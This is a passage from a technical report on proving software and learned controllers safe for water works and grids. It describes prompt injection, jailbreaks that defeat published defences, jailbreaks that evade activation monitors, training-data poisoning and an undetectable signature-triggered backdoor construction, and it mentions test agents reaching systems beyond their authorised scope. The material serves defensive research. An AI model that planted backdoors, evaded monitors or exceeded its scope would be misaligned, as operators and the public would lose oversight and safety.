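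The best agent on Vero, a version of GPT-5.5, proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 programs. Every agent failed to finish the same ten programs. The hardest specifications depend on facts that several modules share, which an agent must first discover and prove in the right order. Ye and colleagues count only finished programs because a program with one unproved specification could still contain the bug that the proof would have ruled out. But each run lasted 90 minutes, and some of the weaker agents were still writing proofs when time ran out.

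In larger projects, people still direct the work. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of Move, a language for financial contracts, in 27 working days with Claude's help, according to Lean's slides. Working alone would have taken him five to six months, or roughly four times as long, but that figure is only an estimate. In 2025, an engineer at Galois, a formal methods company, found that Claude proved many difficult steps but occasionally misunderstood a concept and built on the mistake. The engineer thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

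*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor GPT-5.1 could complete a sample theorem from seL4. This was only one theorem, and both models are now old. A more lasting concern for industrial equipment is that the benchmarks largely leave out concurrency, where several programs run at once and share data. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this gap in Vero, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* describes it in earlier benchmarks. Concurrency lay behind both the alarm failure of 2003 and the laboratory attack on the PLC that sorts workpieces.

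The agents in Vero sometimes made a proof easier by choosing a simpler, slower algorithm. This was legitimate because the specifications had no speed requirements. For a PLC, engineers would have to include the watchdog timer's time limit in the specification.

### Why the specification is still the hard part

Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real software problems and found that about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85 to 95 per cent, but having it write the specification itself brought no improvement.

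Only 56 per cent of the model's specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually described only part of the required behaviour. Ma and colleagues also report audit failures for 92 per cent of unsolved problems and 51 per cent of solved ones. Both rates are higher than the 44 per cent failure rate implied by the first figure, which is inconsistent unless they counted differently. AI agents also wrote the reference specifications, which AI auditors and mechanical checks screened for mistakes.

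People make similar mistakes. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark were arguably wrong, and its creators accepted every finding. In another 13 cases, the English description had more than one reasonable meaning.

A specification that demands too much eventually makes the proof difficult or impossible. If two requirements contradict each other, for example, no program can satisfy both, so any attempt to prove one correct will fail. Ye and colleagues used this by letting agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program violated it, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Attempting a proof doesn't expose a specification that demands too little in the same way, because such a specification makes the proof easier.

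In one of Vero's examples, the specification for a bank ledger requires a new account to have a balance of zero. That requirement alone would permit a program that erased every other account whenever somebody opened a new one. Ma and colleagues look for such weaknesses by introducing small errors into a correct program, one at a time. If the proof still succeeds after "greater than" is changed to "less than", the specification is too weak to rule out that error. The method works only for mistakes that resemble the ones the testers introduce.

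The water testbed's published requirements had a similar gap. They included nothing about tank levels, so an AI could have proved that the control program met all of them without finding the overflow bug.

### Will anything less than a proof be safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that humanity will need proofs to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They expect every AGI to hack as well as the best humans, and they consider it very likely that a malicious AI will find and exploit the flaws in any system that has not been proven safe. A valid proof would hold however intelligent the attacker was. They want critical infrastructure to use hardware that runs only programs with a machine-checked proof of safety.

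*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) makes the same argument in a more practical form. A person would write the specification, and an AI would write the program and the proof. The person would then need only a small proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. Because checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, nobody would have to trust the AI.

The part of the argument about attackers looks stronger now than it did in 2023, given how many flaws AI models have since found. CompCert and seL4 support the claim that proofs prevent flaws that testing misses. But an unproved system doesn't necessarily have an exploitable flaw. Dullien's flat-array server was just as safe the day before he published his proof, although nobody could have been sure of it. The argument is most convincing for large programs, which are rarely free of flaws by luck.

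AI also helped to find both of the Lean flaws described above, Claude in one case and GPT-5.6 in the other. A capable attacker would presumably also search the software that the proof relies on and the code that it doesn't cover. Anyone who trusts the 300-line checker must also trust the Python interpreter, operating system and processor that it runs on.

Proving that a computer admits only users with valid credentials does not protect it from an attacker who has them. Tegmark and Omohundro write that this access requirement is quite easy to specify. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 had valid credentials, and so did those who used default passwords in Pennsylvania and Poland, so every one of those systems could have met the specification during the attack. They also repeat the claim that the launch code for US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. If that is true, a lock proven correct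 would still have opened for anyone who entered that code.

A more useful specification would limit what a logged-in user can do, for instance by forbidding anyone to close a generator's breaker while the generator is out of step with the grid. But the proof would then have to cover the generator's behaviour as well as the software's.

### Can a proof reach the physical world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and others, 2024) proposes a general framework for such guarantees. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks an AI's outputs against both. Nora Ammann, a co-author, defends the framework in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where she quotes the critic Andrew Dickson at length.

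Dickson objects that a proof of this type is about a model, and that any model of a physical system will be simplified and uncertain. Engineers used formal methods on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. A guarantee about a physical system would also need detailed data about its initial state. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

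Ammann agrees that a model always differs from the world but replies that it does not have to be exact. It can deliberately allow for more outcomes than will occur, which specialists call a sound over-approximation. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature.

For the raw-water tank, engineers can take a rate that the inflow never exceeds and use it in the earlier formula for the highest possible water level, without knowing the inflow at every moment. Suppose the water normally rises by 0.5 millimetres a second and the engineers assume a maximum of 5. With one reading a second and 200 millimetres between the trigger and the limit, they still have 195 millimetres to spare. The short time horizon is not a serious problem either, because if each cycle that starts safely also ends safely, the same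 step-by-step argument as for the box around the points covers any number of cycles.

The guarantee fails if the valve sticks open or the sensor readings are false, as they were when Stuxnet played back recordings. Dickson is right that no proof about the program can prevent this. But Garcia and colleagues' simplified model still exposed the overflow bug, which tests on the plant had missed. So a proof based on an imperfect model can be worth having, as long as its owners know which assumptions to watch.

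The method looks much less promising for a national grid. Experts took almost 11 months to explain the Iberian blackout after it happened. Engineers could assume the worst about every generator in advance, but the resulting model might allow so many possibilities that nobody could prove the grid safe under any conditions. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope of useful over-approximations "risible". That may be a fair judgement of a continent's electricity supply, though it is too harsh for a water tank.

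Ammann points out that a guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a component overheating is at most 1 per cent. She also wants a monitor that compares the real system with the model and switches to a more cautious controller if they diverge. The same commenter thinks monitoring is a good idea but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. However, the guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions, which monitoring can check. The proof for the tank assumes a maximum inflow, and a flow meter can show whether the inflow stays below it.

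Much depends on whether AI will help with the models as well as the proofs. Ammann expects AI to speed up both but acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about how soon. So far, AI agents have become much better at proving a given statement, but their specifications for ordinary software are still unreliable, and a model of a chemical plant is harder to check than a specification for a chart.

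Critics of the framework also ask how anyone could know that a proof applies to a particular machine. Triton changed the firmware in a safety controller's memory, and a proof about the original firmware would not have covered the altered version. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. In Poland, nobody had turned on the signature checks, which are a much simpler version of the same safeguard.

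## Learned controllers and their unexplained behaviour

Engineers can relate each line of an ordinary control program to something the plant needs. They can't do this with a learned controller, because its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules they wrote. Most of the evidence about how attackers exploit trained models comes from game-playing programs and language models, so applying it to a water works requires some care.

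### What engineers write and what training produces

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope (2023) distinguishes three levels of a trained system. People write the training code, which determines how the model's artificial neurons connect and how training scores the results. The weights are large tables of numbers that store what training produced. The activations are temporary numbers the model calculates from the weights and a particular input.

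Suppose engineers wanted a learned controller for the raw-water tank. They might give each second of simulated operation a penalty of

(*h* − *h*₀)² + *c* · *E*

where *h* is the water level, *h*₀ is the level they want, *E* is the energy the pump used, and *c* sets how much energy matters. The training program then changes the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction lowers the average penalty. A small network with four inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output has 4,545 adjustable numbers. None of them is the upper trigger level.

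Engineers can read all 4,545 numbers and check the code that multiplies them, but no document explains what each number is for. In Dullien's terms, the intended machine is only the penalty formula and whatever tests the engineers ran. A controller that overflowed the tank once in ten years could still have a very low average penalty.

Learned controllers are also harder to repair precisely. Garcia and colleagues fixed the overflow bug by changing the condition that closes the valve. The owners of a learned controller would usually have to add examples of the failure to its training data and retrain it, which could change its behaviour in other situations.

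Neither of the earlier definitions of an exploit fits well here. When a model makes a disastrous choice, the computer may have performed exactly the multiplications in its code, so it never entered a weird state. The compiled program also does what the source code prescribes, so there is no exploit under Paykin and colleagues' definition either.

### Adversarial inputs and the Go program KataGo

An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses in order to make a model fail. The best-documented case is an attack on KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to defeat KataGo. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo, could query KataGo's network during training, and learned only from its own moves.

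The first opponent won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead, by getting it to pass too early. The researchers added a handwritten rule against such passes, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second opponent against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing at a strength well above the best human players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique from the game records and used it without a computer's help.

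KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A monitor that raised an alarm when this estimate fell would therefore have reacted too late.

KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. This worked against the existing opponent, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network. But after further training, the opponent won 47 per cent of its games against that network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two more defences. In the table, "search steps" measures how far the program looks ahead before each move. The attackers differ between rows. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same research.

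| Program under attack | Defence | Search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Training that included newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
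| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the opponents it had met in training. New opponents still beat it with rings of a slightly different size or shape, though people find these no harder to defend against. The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on the defended program.

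The defences did help somewhat. The same attacker won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. Longer searches also help, but at 10 million steps a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, and a PLC that has to act every 10 milliseconds has no spare time to search longer.

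A learned controller could likewise outperform human operators on average and still confidently do the wrong thing under some conditions. An attacker might not need to falsify any readings, just as the Go attackers made only legal moves. Someone who controls a large factory's water demand, for example, could try different patterns of use. But they would need a copy of the controller to practise on, or many attempts at the real plant. A tank with two valves also offers far fewer possibilities than a Go board.

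### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before the model exists. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how many harmful documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Their documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

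Researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the share of training text made up by those 250 documents fell from roughly 0.0035 per cent to 0.00016 per cent. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

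Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and does little harm. The experiment does not establish that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, or that the same number would work on the far larger models that companies now sell.

The equivalent for a water works would be its own records. If engineers retrain a controller every year on logged readings, anyone who can write to the log can influence the next controller. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 would have had plenty of time to do this. Undiagnosed faults could have a similar effect without an attacker, since a model trained on readings from a drifting sensor will treat the drift as normal.

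Engineers may also train a controller in a simulator to avoid experimenting on a working plant. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rathbun and colleagues in which changes to the simulator's behaviour planted a backdoor in the controller trained in it. A buyer who inspected only the recorded data would miss this.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

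Souly and colleagues knew their trigger phrase, so they could test for it. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that a buyer has no practical way to detect. One of their constructions uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

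1. The trainer trains an ordinary, accurate model.
2. The trainer adds a check that treats part of the input as a message and the remaining part, such as the last digits of many readings, as its signature.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every normal input, the model gives its ordinary answer.
4. If it is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer chose.

To find a difference by testing, the buyer would have to forge a digital signature. The proof therefore assumes that the buyer has a realistic amount of computing time and that secure signatures exist, an assumption that banks and software companies also rely on. It also assumes that the buyer can only submit inputs and see outputs, because someone who examined the weights might notice the extra check.

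In a stronger result, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can hide a backdoor even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. The trainer replaces numbers that should be random with secretly chosen ones that still look random. The proof covers only certain simple types of model and needs further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved the same for large language models. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that owners can sometimes remove a backdoor they cannot detect, if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern.

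A water utility that buys a trained controller can't rule out a backdoor by testing it before installation, however long the tests last. Using the backdoor would still be awkward, because the attacker would have to hide a digital signature in the sensor readings. A common type of signature has 512 bits. If an attacker could set the last two bits of 16 sensor readings, each scan cycle would carry 32 bits and the signature would take 16 cycles. The attacker would have to send these readings digitally, since a real sensor's noise would spoil the signature, and the model would have to consider past readings as well as present ones. The supplier is the more immediate worry, because only it would have the key.

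### Prompt injection

Language models accept maintenance notes, emails and alarm logs as well as numbers. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input data that the model then follows as an instruction.

Databases had a similar problem, in which a user's text became part of a query. Programmers solved it by sending the query and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's instructions, the operator's question and the contents of a document as one sequence of text fragments, and processes them all with the same weights. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but the marks are part of the same input. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this lack of separation as the absence of a hard security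 boundary.

Filtering out anything that looks like an instruction would be a poor solution for a plant. A note such as "keep valve 3 closed until the seal is replaced" is an instruction, and an assistant that ignored it might flood a workshop. The assistant has to determine whether the writer had the authority to give the instruction, which may not be clear from the text alone.

Tests of defences have gone much the same way as the Go experiments. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues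 (2026) trace such overestimates of a defence's strength to tests that use fixed sets of attacks or weak attacks that aren't adapted to the defence.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how extra safety training affected a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how often three kinds of jailbreak succeeded within ten attempts.

| Type of attack | Before safety training | After safety training |
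|---|---|---|
| Another model repeatedly rewrites the request | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made disguises for the request | 86% | 83% |
| Calculated from the model's own weights | 36% | 67% |

The training helped against one attack, barely affected another and apparently made the third more effective. The attacks were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, and the model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages do not apply to a plant's assistant. But a supplier who tested only the first attack would have reported a clear improvement.

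### Orchestration software as a weird machine

Companies rarely use a language model on its own. Orchestration software connects it to email, databases and other programs, and often stores the passwords for all of them. In *Weird Machine Compositors*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) studied one such product, n8n, whose users can write short expressions that the software runs as code. A sandbox, or restricted environment, is supposed to stop those expressions from doing anything dangerous.

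The n8n sandbox looked for risky names in each expression and replaced them with safe versions. It had rules for 25 kinds of syntax, while the standard description of the language lists 72. Cohen and Fogel reported a bypass on 21 December 2025, and n8n released a patch within two days. They reported a second bypass on 24 December. n8n added nine more protections in January 2026, but in February a single expression bypassed them all because it escaped at a stage before they took effect.

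Another flaw came from how two steps interacted. The first inserted a visitor's answer into a web page, and the second ran any expressions it found on that page. A stranger could therefore fill in a public form and get n8n to run code in the same process that held the stored passwords. Cohen and Fogel call this pattern "trust laundering" because each step gives its input the same level of trust that the step itself has.

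Cohen and Fogel consider this type of sandbox unfixable, partly because the language keeps gaining new syntax. Their evidence doesn't fully support that claim, since some of the 47 missing kinds of syntax may be harmless, and a few bypasses of one product cannot prove that every sandbox of this type will fail. Their employer, Pillar Security, also sells protection for AI systems. But other researchers independently broke the same sandbox, and the developers of Java abandoned a comparable mechanism after years of similar repairs. Cohen and Fogel recommend permitting a short list of safe operations instead of blocking a long list of dangerous ones.

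None of these flaws was in a language model, so a better model would not have prevented them. A plant could unknowingly build the same chain and let a contractor change a setting without anyone deciding to allow it. The contractor types a note into a web form, a model summarises it, the summary becomes a work order, and another program changes the setting because work orders normally come from staff.

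Some developers propose using a second trained model to predict the effect of each action before the system carries it out. Imgrund and colleagues tested models that predict the effects of computer commands and found that, for some categories of command, attackers could cause wrong predictions in up to 95 per cent of cases. In one example, the model's prediction relied on a setting that usually exists. The setting was missing on the real computer, and the command deleted system files. Such a model would be prone to similar errors at a plant whose drawings omit last year's changes.

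### How far researchers can explain a model

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model's weights and activations produce its outputs. In principle, it could give owners the explanation they lack of how a learned controller behaves. Wang and colleagues began to do this for KataGo by comparing its activations on two boards that differed by one stone, only one of which contained a complete ring. The activations differed mainly in a few groups of neurons in one layer, but finding them did not produce a defence.

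Wen and colleagues studied five language models that sometimes followed injected instructions and sometimes resisted them. They changed the models' activations to learn what those activations cause.

1. They recorded a model's activations at one layer in cases where it resisted, and calculated the average.
2. They repeated a case where it had followed the injected instruction, but replaced the activations at that layer with the average.
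3. They let the model finish its answer and checked whether it now resisted.

In the main 36-layer model, a simple classifier could recognise an attack with at least 80 per cent accuracy from the first layer onwards. Replacing the activations had little effect before layer 19, but at layer 24 it changed the outcome about 92 per cent of the time. In the other models, replacing activations also had an effect mainly in the later layers.

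The method worked much less well on more varied attacks. In two public collections with more diverse wording, the replacement changed the outcome in only about 12 per cent of cases. In Wen and colleagues' first test with instructions hidden in retrieved documents, it succeeded 43 per cent of the time, but random numbers of the same size worked just as often. They suspect that their average mixed too many topics. Attacks hidden in documents matter most to a plant, because an attacker's text would probably arrive in a log or a maintenance note.

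A model can also contain accurate information that it does not rely on. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined models that generate moves in a board game. A probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, could reconstruct the position on the board. But whether the probe got the position right was only weakly related to whether the model's next move was legal. Engineers who found the correct water level in a controller's activations would still need to check that the controller used it to decide when to close the valve.

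Researchers often cannot explain in detail how a model produced even a single answer. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular outputs. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A more modest aim is to notice when an output has an unusual internal cause, without fully explaining it. The Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, proposed this in 2022 as mechanistic anomaly detection. In a simple version, researchers record activations in cases they trust and calculate the mean *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of each one. For a new case with activation *a*, the score

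*z* = (*a* − *μ*) / *σ*

shows how unusual that activation is. A command to close a valve might be perfectly normal while the activations behind it are not, which the earlier comparison between a plant's readings and a model of the plant could not reveal.

David Johnston and colleagues tested several such detectors in 2025 on models they had trained to answer incorrectly when a particular name appeared in the question. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. An attacker who knows about a detector can try to avoid it. In late 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues wrote jailbreaks that produced ordinary-looking activations. These jailbreaks often reduced the share of harmful requests that one type of monitor caught from 100 per cent to zero, while 90 per cent of them still worked.

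As of late 2026, researchers can often find where in a model to change a known behaviour, and can sometimes explain an individual output, but they have no general method for showing that a large model contains no other dangerous behaviour. Small controllers are easier to analyse than the language models a plant might buy to read its maintenance notes.

### Do the lessons of software security apply to AI?

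Some AI safety researchers think designers should approach AI safety the way security specialists approach software. According to LessWrong's entry on the security mindset, a designer could go on finding and patching flaws forever, so a secure system needs a positive argument that it is safe, with as few assumptions as possible and good reasons to believe each one.

The security practitioner elspood (2022) takes a similar view in *Security Mindset*, based on more than 20 years of testing and defending software. One organisation had the same flaw in its website every year because its developers kept blocking the latest attack without fixing the cause. More generally, if nobody designs a system to withstand a certain failure, it will tend to fail that way, and developers are bad at imagining failures. Elspood also doubts that more than a few substantial programs could survive a year with a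 million-dollar reward for anyone who broke them. These claims rest on experience rather than measurement, but the history of Apache, Bash and Log4j fits them well.

Pope argues that machine learning is too different for these lessons to apply. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model usually does little damage, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption method can ruin it. Engineers can often add together the weights of separately trained models and get a working model. Models also tend to become more robust as they get larger, unlike programs, which tend to have more flaws.

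Pope also argues that training has no adversary. A security measure that stops 99 per cent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers switch to the remaining 1 per cent. But if a training method gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time, nothing in the training process will search for the exceptions. Pope accepts that a model that had already acquired harmful aims would be an adversary, and that some users attack released models.

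His first argument is right about random errors but not about chosen ones. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every input is wrong by 0.01. If the errors are random, most of them cancel out, and the total typically changes by

0.1 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.1

If an attacker chooses the direction of each error to match the sign of its weight, nothing cancels, and the total changes by

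0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10

which is 100 times as much. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation for adversarial images in 2014. Real networks are more complicated, but the bit flips in graphics memory described earlier followed a similar pattern. For a controller with only 16 inputs, the attacker's advantage in this calculation shrinks from 100 times to four, which is a good reason to keep the number of inputs small.

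Making a model larger is not a reliable defence either. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two models from the same family, one with 0.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. Breaking the larger one with the attack calculated from its weights took about 20 times as much computing power as breaking the smaller one. With ready-made disguises it took less than three times as much, so an attacker would presumably choose those.

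The argument about adversaries concerns how a model acquires its values, so it does not help a plant that attackers are already trying to enter. Pope's concession about hostile users applies directly to water works and power grids. If a defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each independent attempt, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Attackers who can practise on their own copy of the system can make those attempts without being noticed.

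Pope also suggests that a model does not have to withstand every hostile input if it tries to avoid such inputs, as people avoid situations where they might behave badly. A chatbot could perhaps do this by ending a suspicious conversation, but a controller has to keep reading its sensors, and ignoring a strange reading may be the worst thing it can do when a tank is full.

Pope's reply is still reasonable for some equipment. A small learned controller that adjusts a pump's speed from four wired sensors, and was trained on data outsiders could not alter, faces mostly random errors, so its average performance is informative. If the owners connected it to a network, retrained it on shared logs or added a language model that reads contractors' notes, they would need elspood's approach, even if the controller's weights had not changed.

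In software security, Elspood eventually found ways to make about 80 per cent of web application flaws impossible for developers to introduce, typically by removing a dangerous capability. Rust removed most memory errors from new Android code in much the same way. Trained models have no equivalent safeguard so far. The researchers who attacked KataGo hoped that a different type of network might provide one, but it lost 78 per cent of its games when they attacked it.

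## Limiting what an AI controller can do

Engineers cannot yet be sure that training has removed every dangerous behaviour from a model, but they can restrict what its commands do to a plant. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their authorised scope, so these restrictions should work regardless of how the model behaves. The table compares four ways to impose them.

| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
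|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network | The outputs obey a stated rule for every input in a stated range | The weights stay the same, the proof tool is correct, and the rule covers the real danger |
| Proof for each command | No command reaches the plant without a valid safety argument | The model of the plant is sound, and the controller can find a proof in time |
| Run-time guard | A small program blocks or replaces commands that would break a stated limit | Sensors and valves work, and a safe alternative exists |
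| Physical limit | One quantity cannot pass a fixed value, whatever any computer commands | The device is the right size and in working order |

### Proving properties of the network

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises an aircraft whether to turn when another one comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so any number of tests leaves some inputs untested.

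To cover those gaps, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tried to prove rules about the networks. Each network has 300 neurons, and each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if positive, or 0 if not. If engineers knew which neurons were outputting 0, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could determine whether any input breaks a rule. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The researchers' program starts with values that may not match what some neurons would output, corrects these mismatches one at a time, and considers both cases only for neurons it repeatedly fails to correct. It often had to consider both cases for only about a tenth of the neurons before the rest were settled.

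Katz and colleagues checked 171 combinations of rule and network, covering ten rules, some of them on many networks. They proved that the rule held in 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. Thirty-five of the violations were of a single rule, and the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the rule too strict. The other violation was a real fault. When the other aircraft was far above or below and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should have either repeated that advice or reported no conflict, but for at least one input it did neither. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

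Proof tools have become much faster since then. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions about the same aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The leading tools calculate bounds on each neuron's output and divide the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, a number between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges would calculate bounds of −1 and 1. If the tool divides the range of *x* into ten equal parts and treats each separately, the bounds shrink to −0.1 and 0.1, which is enough to prove that the result never exceeds 0.2.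 Better tools also track linear relations between neurons, so they need fewer divisions.

The next table shows how α,β-CROWN, the competition's overall winner, performed on networks of different sizes. A question counts as solved if the tool either proved the rule or found an input that breaks it.

| Networks | Adjustable numbers in each | Inputs each question covers | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
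| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | A region of the aircraft's possible states | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded range of states | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | Changes in demand around a known case | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
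| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels, or all pixels, of one image | 18 of 18 |

The small learned controller imagined earlier for the raw-water tank, with its 4,545 adjustable numbers, is well within this range. Its owners could reasonably hope to prove a rule such as "never open the inlet when the reading is above the upper trigger". But proofs can be hard even for small controllers. Only two tools solved all 80 questions about the 275-number quadcopter controller, and the next best solved nine.

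The power-flow networks predict how a grid should share demand among its generators, and the benchmark tests whether those predictions stay close enough to the grid's physical limits. It includes only cases in which a simple automated attack found no violation. The winner found violations in six of them, which supports using proof tools even where a proof may be impossible.

The result for VGGNet-16 is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because each proof covers only changes to a single picture. Large language models are even further from being verified. One of the competition's networks classifies sentences, but it has only about 4,000 adjustable numbers, and other software, including a language model, first reduces each sentence to 30 numbers.

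The proof tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded at least one wrong answer, or a claimed violation without a valid example, for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one such error among more than 3,000 answers. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 rules, compared with the winner's 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs, so ACT's score needs confirmation. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, came second overall, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that separate software can check.

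To show that following the network's advice prevents a collision, a proof has to include how the aircraft moves. Researchers have tried to include motion for simple control tasks with the safety certificates in the table. A certificate is a function that marks some states as safe, and the proof shows that every marked state is within the limits and that the controlled system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. The quadcopter proofs also include the aircraft's motion, but they represent it with another small neural network, trained to approximate the real dynamics. If that approximation is poor, the proof does not establish that the real quadcopter is safe.

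### A proof for every command

Another approach is to require a proof that each action is safe before the controller can take it, without proving the controller itself safe. The verifier in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues can be used this way. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) make checking an AI's plans and actions central to this programme.

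At a waterworks, the controller might propose a pumping schedule for the next day and an argument that no tank will overflow or run dry if demand stays within stated bounds. A small program at the plant would check the argument and reject the schedule if any step failed. The program would apply the same test even if an attacker had taken over the controller.

A controller that acts every few milliseconds may have no time to find a proof, so the method suits slow decisions better. It is also still mainly a proposal, and Goldhaber and Omohundro list a working process for real systems among the projects still needed. In 2024, they suggested that within two years an AI tool might need only an afternoon to produce a verified program for safely controlling an industrial process. The Vero results suggest that the forecast was nearly right about the proving, but a plant would also need a reliable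 specification and a model of its pipes and tanks.

A commenter on their article, who had declined to co-author the framework paper, doubts that any of these methods guarantees safety. The commenter regards safety as a property of a whole system, including its social and technical surroundings, and asks what specification for a biology laboratory could prevent dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research. The commenter also offered to bet up to $10,000 against several of the proposed projects. One of these projects was to design a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, as a small test of whether proofs can cover physical objects.

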